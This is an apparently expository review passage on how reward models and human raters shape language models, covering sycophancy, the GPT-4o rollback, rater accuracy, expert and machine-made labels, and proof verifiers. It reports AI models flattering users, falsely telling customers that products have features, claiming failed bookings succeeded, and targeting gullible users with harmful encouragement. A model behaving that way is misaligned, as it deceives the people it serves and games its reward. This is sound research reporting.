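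Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions in which a user states a false belief or challenges an earlier answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The model was explicitly told to agree or correct, so its replies may differ from what it would write unprompted.

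Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the first worked example, it would be exactly 0.5 if the confident wrong answer is treated as the one that agrees. Applying the penalty requires knowing that the belief is false, which is easy for common misconceptions but not for a user's faulty proof, where judging correctness was the original problem. They have not yet tested the remedy in training.

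*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation by showing that models favour suggested answers even before preference training. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if the prompt attributed the suggestion to a professor rather than an unreliable stranger.

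The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer. When the user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the three pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept it. Every later version abandoned its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. If the user instead replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the later versions switched to that option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers.

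This habit comes from training after the initial stage, but preference labels aren't needed to produce it. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after training on example answers, and DPO then weakened it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Some of the example answers may have come from models that had themselves learned from preferences, so human feedback could still be an indirect cause. Yao and colleagues measured only which letter a model chose, and their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and did no reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

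### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

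Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include mathematics and coding, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it mostly measured whether people liked the model, and the update had trained the model partly on whether people liked it.

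The episode shows that approval can rise in a real product while the quality of its advice falls. It is weaker evidence about correctness in mathematics or programming, where OpenAI reported no decline.

### Paid raters and users

A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's question. The developer can screen raters, give them instructions and reference material, and pay them more for accuracy. Users rate answers to their own questions, often within seconds and before they have acted on the advice. A user who asks a question based on a misconception has that misconception, while an independent rater might not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

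The distinction between users and paid raters is less clear in practice. Wen and colleagues had paid raters judge the results, but the general reward model they used had learned from Chatbot Arena voters, who write their own prompts as users do. Paid raters can also favour an answer because it seems kinder to the user, whatever the raters believe. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in data from crowdworkers who had talked with the models themselves.

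*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants in a simulated shop where customers could see only the products' prices and had to ask about everything else. After RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed far more often that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When it had no information about that feature, it made the claim in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before the training. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it still made the claim in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%.

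Unlike the reading model with its shortened stories, this model had the relevant information in many of the cases where it misled customers, who had no way to check what it told them. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to separate multiple-choice questions. They conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the products, but that its statements to customers had become less dependent on its beliefs.

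Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users asked for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice.

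Tests on an average sample of users could easily miss behaviour that affects one user in fifty, and standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users, but not how often it would learn to do so from real ratings.

### Whether the judge can tell

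The argument depends on the reward model scoring convincing wrong answers above correct ones. If it does, the rest follows fairly easily, since training amplifies the difference and people tend to share the reward model's weaknesses. If correct answers score higher, training on approval improves accuracy, as it did in the rerun with full stories. How often raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one has to be measured, and it surely varies by field.

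In most of the experiments where models became more misleading, the source of the reward lacked information. The reward model was not given the story, the customer could not see the product's features, and the traveller could not see that the booking had failed. A mathematical proof is different because everything needed to check it is on the page. A rater who accepts a wrong proof lacks skill or time, and more of either might solve the problem. The programming experiment is the closest to this case, but its training reward was based on two easy tests.

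A better experiment would train copies of one model on problems whose answers a program can check, changing only the source of the reward. One copy would learn from the ratings of experts with ample time, another from ratings by the same experts with a few minutes per answer, a third from ratings by the people who asked the questions, and a fourth from whether its answers were correct. All the copies would see the complete problems. New raters would then judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The researchers would report accuracy, the false positive rate on problems that every copy got wrong, and the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted.

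If the copy trained by unhurried experts made errors that were no more convincing than those of the copy trained on true correctness, the argument would fail for raters of that quality. If its errors were still clearly more convincing, better raters would not be enough, and developers would need a check that does not depend on persuading anyone.

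## Whether people can recognise a correct answer

The four views rest on different guesses about p, the probability that a rater shown a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same question prefers the correct one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct answer a reward advantage of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.10 when p is 75%, 0.20 when p is 55%, and −0.20 when p is 45%.

Supporters of automatic checks expect p, the chance that a rater prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, to be low on hard problems. Those who want experts to judge each step think that better raters with a narrower task can raise it. Pessimists expect it to drop below 50% wherever a wrong answer is convincing. If p stays near 50%, correctness barely affects the reward, so feedback will mostly change how a model presents its answers.

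### Random and systematic errors

A tired rater who sometimes guesses makes random errors. If raters know the right answer but guess half the time, they pick it 75% of the time. If they guess nine times in ten, they pick it 55% of the time. Guessing can't make the reward gap between right and wrong answers negative, but it raises the number of labels needed. To place the rate of correct picks two standard errors above 50%, a developer needs about 16 comparisons if the rate is 75% and about 400 if it is 55%.

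Raters make systematic errors when something about the wrong answers attracts them, as in Wen and colleagues' study. These errors can push a rater's chance of being right below 50%, and asking more people then makes the labels worse. If five raters vote independently, the majority is right 90% of the time when each rater is right 75% of the time, but only 41% of the time when each is right 45% of the time.

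A high average accuracy can hide raters' poor judgement on hard questions. Suppose raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time on the easier 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 75%. But a reward model that can tell the two kinds of question apart learns to score correct answers 2.20 higher than incorrect ones on the easy questions and 0.41 lower on the hard ones, where the language model most needs help.

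### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one likely cause of systematic error, which is how confident an answer sounds. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

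| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. The researchers found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers they checked and 24.6% of the assertive ones. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so that difference could be due to chance, and they knew what the experiment was about. But chance can't explain why the crowdworkers found so few errors in the assertive answers.

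Taken at face value, the figures mean that crowdworkers noticed about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and 57% of those in cautious ones. Suppose a rater who notices an error picks the other answer, and one who misses it picks whichever answer reads better. If the wrong answer reads better 60% of the time, the probability p of picking the correct answer is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.4, or 45%, for assertive errors and 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.4, or 74%, for cautious ones. The same raters would produce a reward gap of about −0.2 for assertive errors and 1.1 for cautious ones.

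Other crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. In the first part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the second part, answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note, however, that good answers may just seem more assertive.

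Asking about errors directly did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers included answers that belonged to a different question, crowdworkers rated them as less factual, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected their other ratings of it. The researchers suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might do better.

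### Ratings and comparisons

Raters' verdicts may also depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate single answers from 1 to 7, while another 13 compared the same answers in pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two methods gave different verdicts on 59% of 500 pairs.

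The disagreement between the two methods is milder than it sounds, because most of it involves ties. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while they produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

Some of the conflict between ratings and comparisons is also ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, and the two matched 62.7% of the time, with a tie called by only one side counting as half a match. Under the same scoring, the combined ratings of three workers matched the combined comparisons of three workers 63.1% of the time. Combining three workers' answers should have made these verdicts steadier than one person's, so the method of asking may still have had some effect.

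The way people judged answers affected which reward model looked better. In one study, researchers used labels from GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. Nobody checked which answers were correct, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons are better for identifying correct answers.

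### Hiring qualified raters

If ordinary crowdworkers miss errors, the obvious response is to hire people who know the subject. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at the chip company NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their public dataset has 40,476 preference pairs, with prompts from real conversations with chatbots and answers from 17 models. Raters of the 4,918 science and mathematics pairs needed a relevant degree, and raters of the 8,857 coding pairs needed work experience in software engineering. Another 8,063 pairs were in languages other than English and required fluency. The remaining 18,638 were general. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

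Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". They explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

Agreement between raters was 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version weights disagreements by the square of their size, so the score falls very little when one rater chooses "better" and another chooses "slightly better". Wang and colleagues calculated the figure after cleaning the data. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They also removed any pair for which a rater had called both answers invalid.

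This cleaning is sensible preparation for training, but it raises the agreement figure. Even if five raters chose between two answers at random, at least three would always agree. Suppose five raters give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where a positive score favours the second answer. The cleaned data will contain only 1, 2 and 2, which looks close to unanimous, although two of the five raters preferred the first answer, one of them strongly. The researchers attribute the agreement to recruitment and quality control as well as the cleaning, and the published figure doesn't separate their effects.

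High agreement would not prove that the raters were right, because three people fooled by the same confidently stated error agree perfectly. Agreement was also nearly the same on the science pairs (0.894) as on the general ones (0.896), so it doesn't show what the raters' degrees added.

### What reward models learned from these labels

Tests with known answers are more informative. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both give a reward model a correct and an incorrect answer and measure how often it scores the correct one higher, so guessing gives 50%. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, the incorrect answers are good GPT-4o answers with errors inserted, some only a word long. RM-Bench also varies the length and formatting of the answers, and in its hard pairs the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

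Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of their data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | General | Science | Code | These three together | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 79.8% | 79.9% | 71.4% | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| RM-Bench: code | 63.1% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| RM-Bench: hard pairs | 67.5% | 70.1% | 52.2% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
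| RM-Bench: overall | 77.1% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 63.6% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 76.5% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 82.1% | 75.0% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| JudgeBench: coding | 59.5% | 66.7% | 54.8% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| JudgeBench: overall | 69.7% | 68.9% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 69.4% |

The best overall scores, 82.4% and 73.7%, belong to two different reward models. The best earlier reward models had scored about 70% and 64%, so careful human labels did produce better judges of correctness. The details are less tidy. Labels from people with science degrees worked about as well as general labels, from roughly a quarter as many pairs. That may be a sign of quality, but the two groups judged different questions, and some of the subject scores rest on few pairs. (The JudgeBench coding percentages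 fit a set of only 42.)

The most surprising result was for code, where training only on the engineers' labels gave the lowest coding score on JudgeBench and left the reward model barely above chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The researchers think this is because their guidelines told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks test only correctness. If so, the engineers may have been able to recognise working code but still produced labels that taught the reward model to prefer well-presented code. Raising p would then require instructions to judge only correctness, as well as qualified raters.

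Style also misled the reward model trained on all three English sets. When both answers were short, it preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9% when the wrong answer also had headings, lists or bold type. For the reward model trained on other languages, the figures were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%.

The team then used these reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The reward model from the three English sets raised Llama's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, and on WildBench, another collection of users' requests, from 52.5 to 60.0. Within WildBench, coding rose from 51.7 to 62.0, while data analysis and mathematics gained the least, rising from 48.2 to 52.5. The reward model that was harder to mislead with style raised the Arena Hard score to only 69.8.

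Language models grade both tests and may like the same style, so these gains are weak evidence that more of the answers were correct.

### Critiques written by a model

Developers can also try to help raters notice errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them. The same contractors then compared critiques of the programs they had altered, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the critic through ordinary RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert.

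The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic also invented more bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critique found more problems than contractors working alone, and invented fewer than the critic did.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

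The comparison between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critic helps raters. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were already more likely to be faulty. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect criticisms. Still, the comparison shows that a single rater misses many faults.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. A critique that helps raters notice errors raises p, but one that persuades every rater of the same mistake can push p below 50%.

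### Reasons as well as choices

A rater's written reasons contain information that the choice between two answers leaves out, and three 2026 studies used those reasons to train reward models. All three used generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward these models for picking the answer that the human rater chose, so a model that guesses at random gets the reward half the time.

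*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same answer as the human expert. o3 identified that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the game. o3-mini praised the preferred answer for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking that the heading was true.

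Models that judge answers often appear to make correct choices for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller specialised judge's. On MATH problems, by contrast, they rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning. However, "flawed" means that the critique did not match the human rater's main points closely enough, so a critique that identified a real fault the rater had missed could also count as flawed.

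Both teams gave the judge extra reward for giving the same reasons as the human, but only when it also made the right choice. In the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% when trained on choices alone. The JudgeBench coding score rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, while the mathematics score stayed at 82.1%. Training on choices alone had made the judge's reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

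The other team also measured correctness directly. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write up to eight solutions to each problem and let the judge pick one.

| | One attempt | Judge trained on choices picks from 8 | Judge trained on choices and reasons picks from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.9% | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| HumanEval+ (coding with tests) | 77.1% | 75.0% | 86.0% |

On code, the judge trained only on choices did slightly worse than taking a single attempt, and it got worse the more solutions it had to choose from. When reasons were added, the same kind of judge picked working programs much more often. HumanEval+ is small, and 11 points on it is about 18 problems, but this is better evidence than a win rate because a computer ran the programs.

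The benefit seems to depend on how developers use the reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice of the better answer. A second model learned from the critiques to write a checklist for each pair, then marked which points the judge had covered, missed or got wrong. Across seven benchmarks, this method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 65.9% with training on choices alone to 69.2%, and the score of a 12-billion-parameter judge from 67.4% to 70.3%.

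When Li and colleagues reran the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues on the same data, it scored 66.3% and 67.2%, about the same as using choices alone. Training the smaller judge only to imitate the human critiques lowered its score from 62.9% to 61.4%.

They also used the larger judges to train a language model and tested it on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies follow precise instructions. The model scored 84.8% before this training. Training with the judge that had learned from choices alone lowered the score to 83.7%, while training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. Because a program does the checking, this gain doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is a gain in following instructions, not in mathematics or medicine.

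All three studies took their human-written reasons from HelpSteer3, so they rely on the same group of raters. They also reward a judge for agreeing with what the raters wrote. This helps when a rater saw the real fault and the judge would otherwise have guessed, but when the rater was wrong, the judge learns both the wrong choice and the wrong reason for it.

### Expert and lay labels on the same answers

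Studies so far have used different raters and different material, so it is hard to say how much expertise raises p. A direct test would give experts and lay raters the same pairs of answers and the same time limit. Each pair would contain one correct answer, according to a key hidden from the raters, and the wrong answer would appear in both a plain and a polished version. The researchers would ask half of each group which answer is better and the other half which is correct, since the engineers' labels suggest that this wording matters. They would report p separately for each subject and kind of error, then train one model on each set of labels and test the models on new problems.

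If lay raters are right 55% of the time and experts 75%, and their errors are mostly random, about 25 lay labels would be as informative as one expert label, and developers could choose between them on price. If lay raters are right less than half the time when a wrong answer is polished, and experts do better than that, no number of lay labels would be enough, and a model trained on them should get worse on those problems. Experts might also fall below 50%, perhaps on long proofs or unfamiliar code. Developers would then need an automatic check or a way to help experts see what they are missing.

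## Whether machine-made labels can replace experts in mathematics

A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before it, and for a long time only a trained reader could judge that. A program cannot check a proof by comparing it with an answer key. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a correct number is weak evidence that the proof is valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read solutions to competition problems that models had answered correctly. When a correct answer also needed a valid proof, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had similar final-answer scores.

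Expert reading is also slow. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators needed about 90 hours to label 864 competition proofs, with two people reading each. At that rate, people would need roughly 550,000 hours to label one proof for every answer R1-Zero wrote during training. A developer training a model on proofs therefore needs a machine to give nearly all the rewards. It is still unclear how much expert judgement the machine needs first.

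### Step labels from final answers

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced an early way to label the steps of a solution automatically. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that point eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The soft label is the share of completions that succeed. The hard label, which the researchers used for training, marks a step as good if at least one completion succeeds.

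The machine-made labels were useful in training. Reinforcement learning with step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% using a reward model trained on outcomes.

But these labels measure a model's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model recovers from a certain mistake in 10% of its completions. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 57%, so the hard version will probably label the mistake as good. A sound step in a problem so difficult that the model finishes it only 10% of the time has the same chance of a good label, so the method can't distinguish it from the mistake. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this noise and the computation needed for the completions as the main problems with the approach.

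In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team found machine-made labels promising but noisy. They trained reward models on four sets of step labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. They also had each reward model pick one of eight attempts at each problem in seven other tests.

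| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Accuracy when picking from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels produced the best error-finder from the fewest solutions, and their advantage came from hard problems. On GSM8K, the error-finder trained on the team's own completion labels scored 74.0, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. This fits the arithmetic above, since completions are least informative about a step when the model writing them rarely finishes the problem.

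The labels rank quite differently in the last column, though the gaps are small and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four reward models. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test grades only final answers, so a reward model's score doesn't suffer if it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. They also found that filtering the data helped. When they kept only the solutions for which the completions and the model judge placed the first error at the same point, they discarded about 60% of the data, and the rest worked about as well as the judge's full set.

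As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, Math-Shepherd's labels still depend on the final answer. They don't help with proving a theorem, because there is no final answer to compare the completions with.

### Teaching a verifier to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published by DeepSeek in November 2025, starts with expert labels. Mathematical experts scored proofs that a model had written for contest problems. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults it found and give a score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0.

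This reward ignored the faults the verifier described, so a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned the full reward even if the fault it reported didn't exist. Reward models trained only on people's choices gave bad justifications for much the same reason. DeepSeek therefore had experts also rate the criticisms on whether the faults were real and justified the score. It trained another model to predict these ratings and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the model trained on the ratings also measured this improvement, so the figure is partly circular.

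The finished verifier then took the expert's place in training the prover, the model that writes the proofs.

### A reward for admitting failure

Models seldom indicate that their proofs have failed. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. DeepSeek found the same problem when it asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in one response. The prover tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

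DeepSeek therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. After each proof, the prover criticises its own work and scores it as the verifier would. If both parts are in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is 1 minus the difference between the prover's score and the verifier's, multiplied by a rating of the self-criticism. If that rating is always 1, the rewards are as follows.

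| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A failed proof scores 0.24 if the prover marks it as failed and 0 if the prover marks it as correct. An ordinary check of the final answer would give 0 in both cases. A correct proof scores far more than 0.24, so a prover that finds a fault does best to repair it before finishing.

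The formula rewards the prover's best guess more than its degree of confidence. If a proof is perfect with probability q and otherwise worthless, scoring it 1 earns q on average, and scoring it 0 earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). Scoring it 1 earns more whenever q is above 50%, so a prover should give its proof a 1 whether it is 55% or 99% sure that the proof is perfect.

### Labelling without people

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek first helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses with each proof. It then automated the labelling, having noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The verifier analyses each proof many times. For every analysis that reports a fault, DeepSeek runs several further checks and decides by vote whether the fault is real. If the checks confirm enough of the lowest-scoring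 analyses, the proof gets that lowest score. If they confirm no faults, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. The procedure works because it repeats the analysis. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, 16 analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never recognises some kind of flaw, every analysis will miss it, the proof will get a score of 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept such proofs unless a check from outside the training loop catches the error.

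Experts graded the final prover's work on 24 contest problems. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the prover kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. The problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, so at least here the verifier agreed with the experts. Because the verifier had learned from expert scores, the experiment doesn't show how well the same system would have done without them.

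### Labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) does without human labels from the start. Its labels come from Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in a formal language. Translating an existing proof into Lean is hard, so a model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) is given a theorem and writes a new numbered proof, with each step in both English and Lean. The model never sees Lean's response, so its mistakes stay in the proof instead of being repaired.

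Lean then checks the formal steps. The English steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it are labelled "incorrect". A formal step can fail because of bad syntax even when the mathematics is fine, so another model reads the error message, tries one repair and classifies the failure. The researchers ended up with 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels. The verifiers they trained read only the English.

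To compare these labels with human ones, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each set for 500 GRPO updates. The human labels came from PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI's contractors had labelled by 2023. The last column shows results for a large commercial model that was only given instructions.

| | Untrained | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
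|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step of a proof judged correctly) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify (difficult open-ended proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| PRMBench (finding the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs graded by people) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

The verifier trained on Lean labels did better than the one trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so the other benchmarks are stronger evidence. IMO-GradingBench is the most relevant to experts because people supplied its grades. Guessing scores about 50 there, so 66.4 is a real but modest achievement. When choosing one of 16 olympiad proofs, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the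 verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

However, this is not quite a direct comparison of Lean with experts. PRM800K contains labelled solutions to problems with short answers, and four of the five tests were at least partly about other kinds of reasoning. The 500 updates also covered less than half of PRM800K but went through the Lean data about three times. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not label the same proofs in another way, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on proofs. The comparison does establish that a developer can now get useful step labels for proofs without paying anyone to read them.

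Human labels clearly outperformed machine-made labels on ProcessBench. The benchmark's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, whereas Lean requires every step to be justified. The researchers think this difference in convention explains most of the human labels' advantage, but they have not tested this.

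### Flagged steps that were sound

Lean checks the formal step, and the result is also used to label the corresponding English sentence. To test how well this worked, the team had Claude Opus 5 review flagged steps without seeing their labels. No person took part in the audit. Some classes of error came from the formalisation, such as when the Lean code applied a lemma whose formal conditions did not hold. Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in these classes to be sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first error fell into one of them.

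Unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds were the two largest classes of mathematical error, and both stayed in the data. In each class, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. With only 30 steps per class, the true share of sound steps could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%, and Opus 5 also makes mistakes. The "correct" labels look much more reliable. In a separate audit, Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs that the pipeline had labelled correct.

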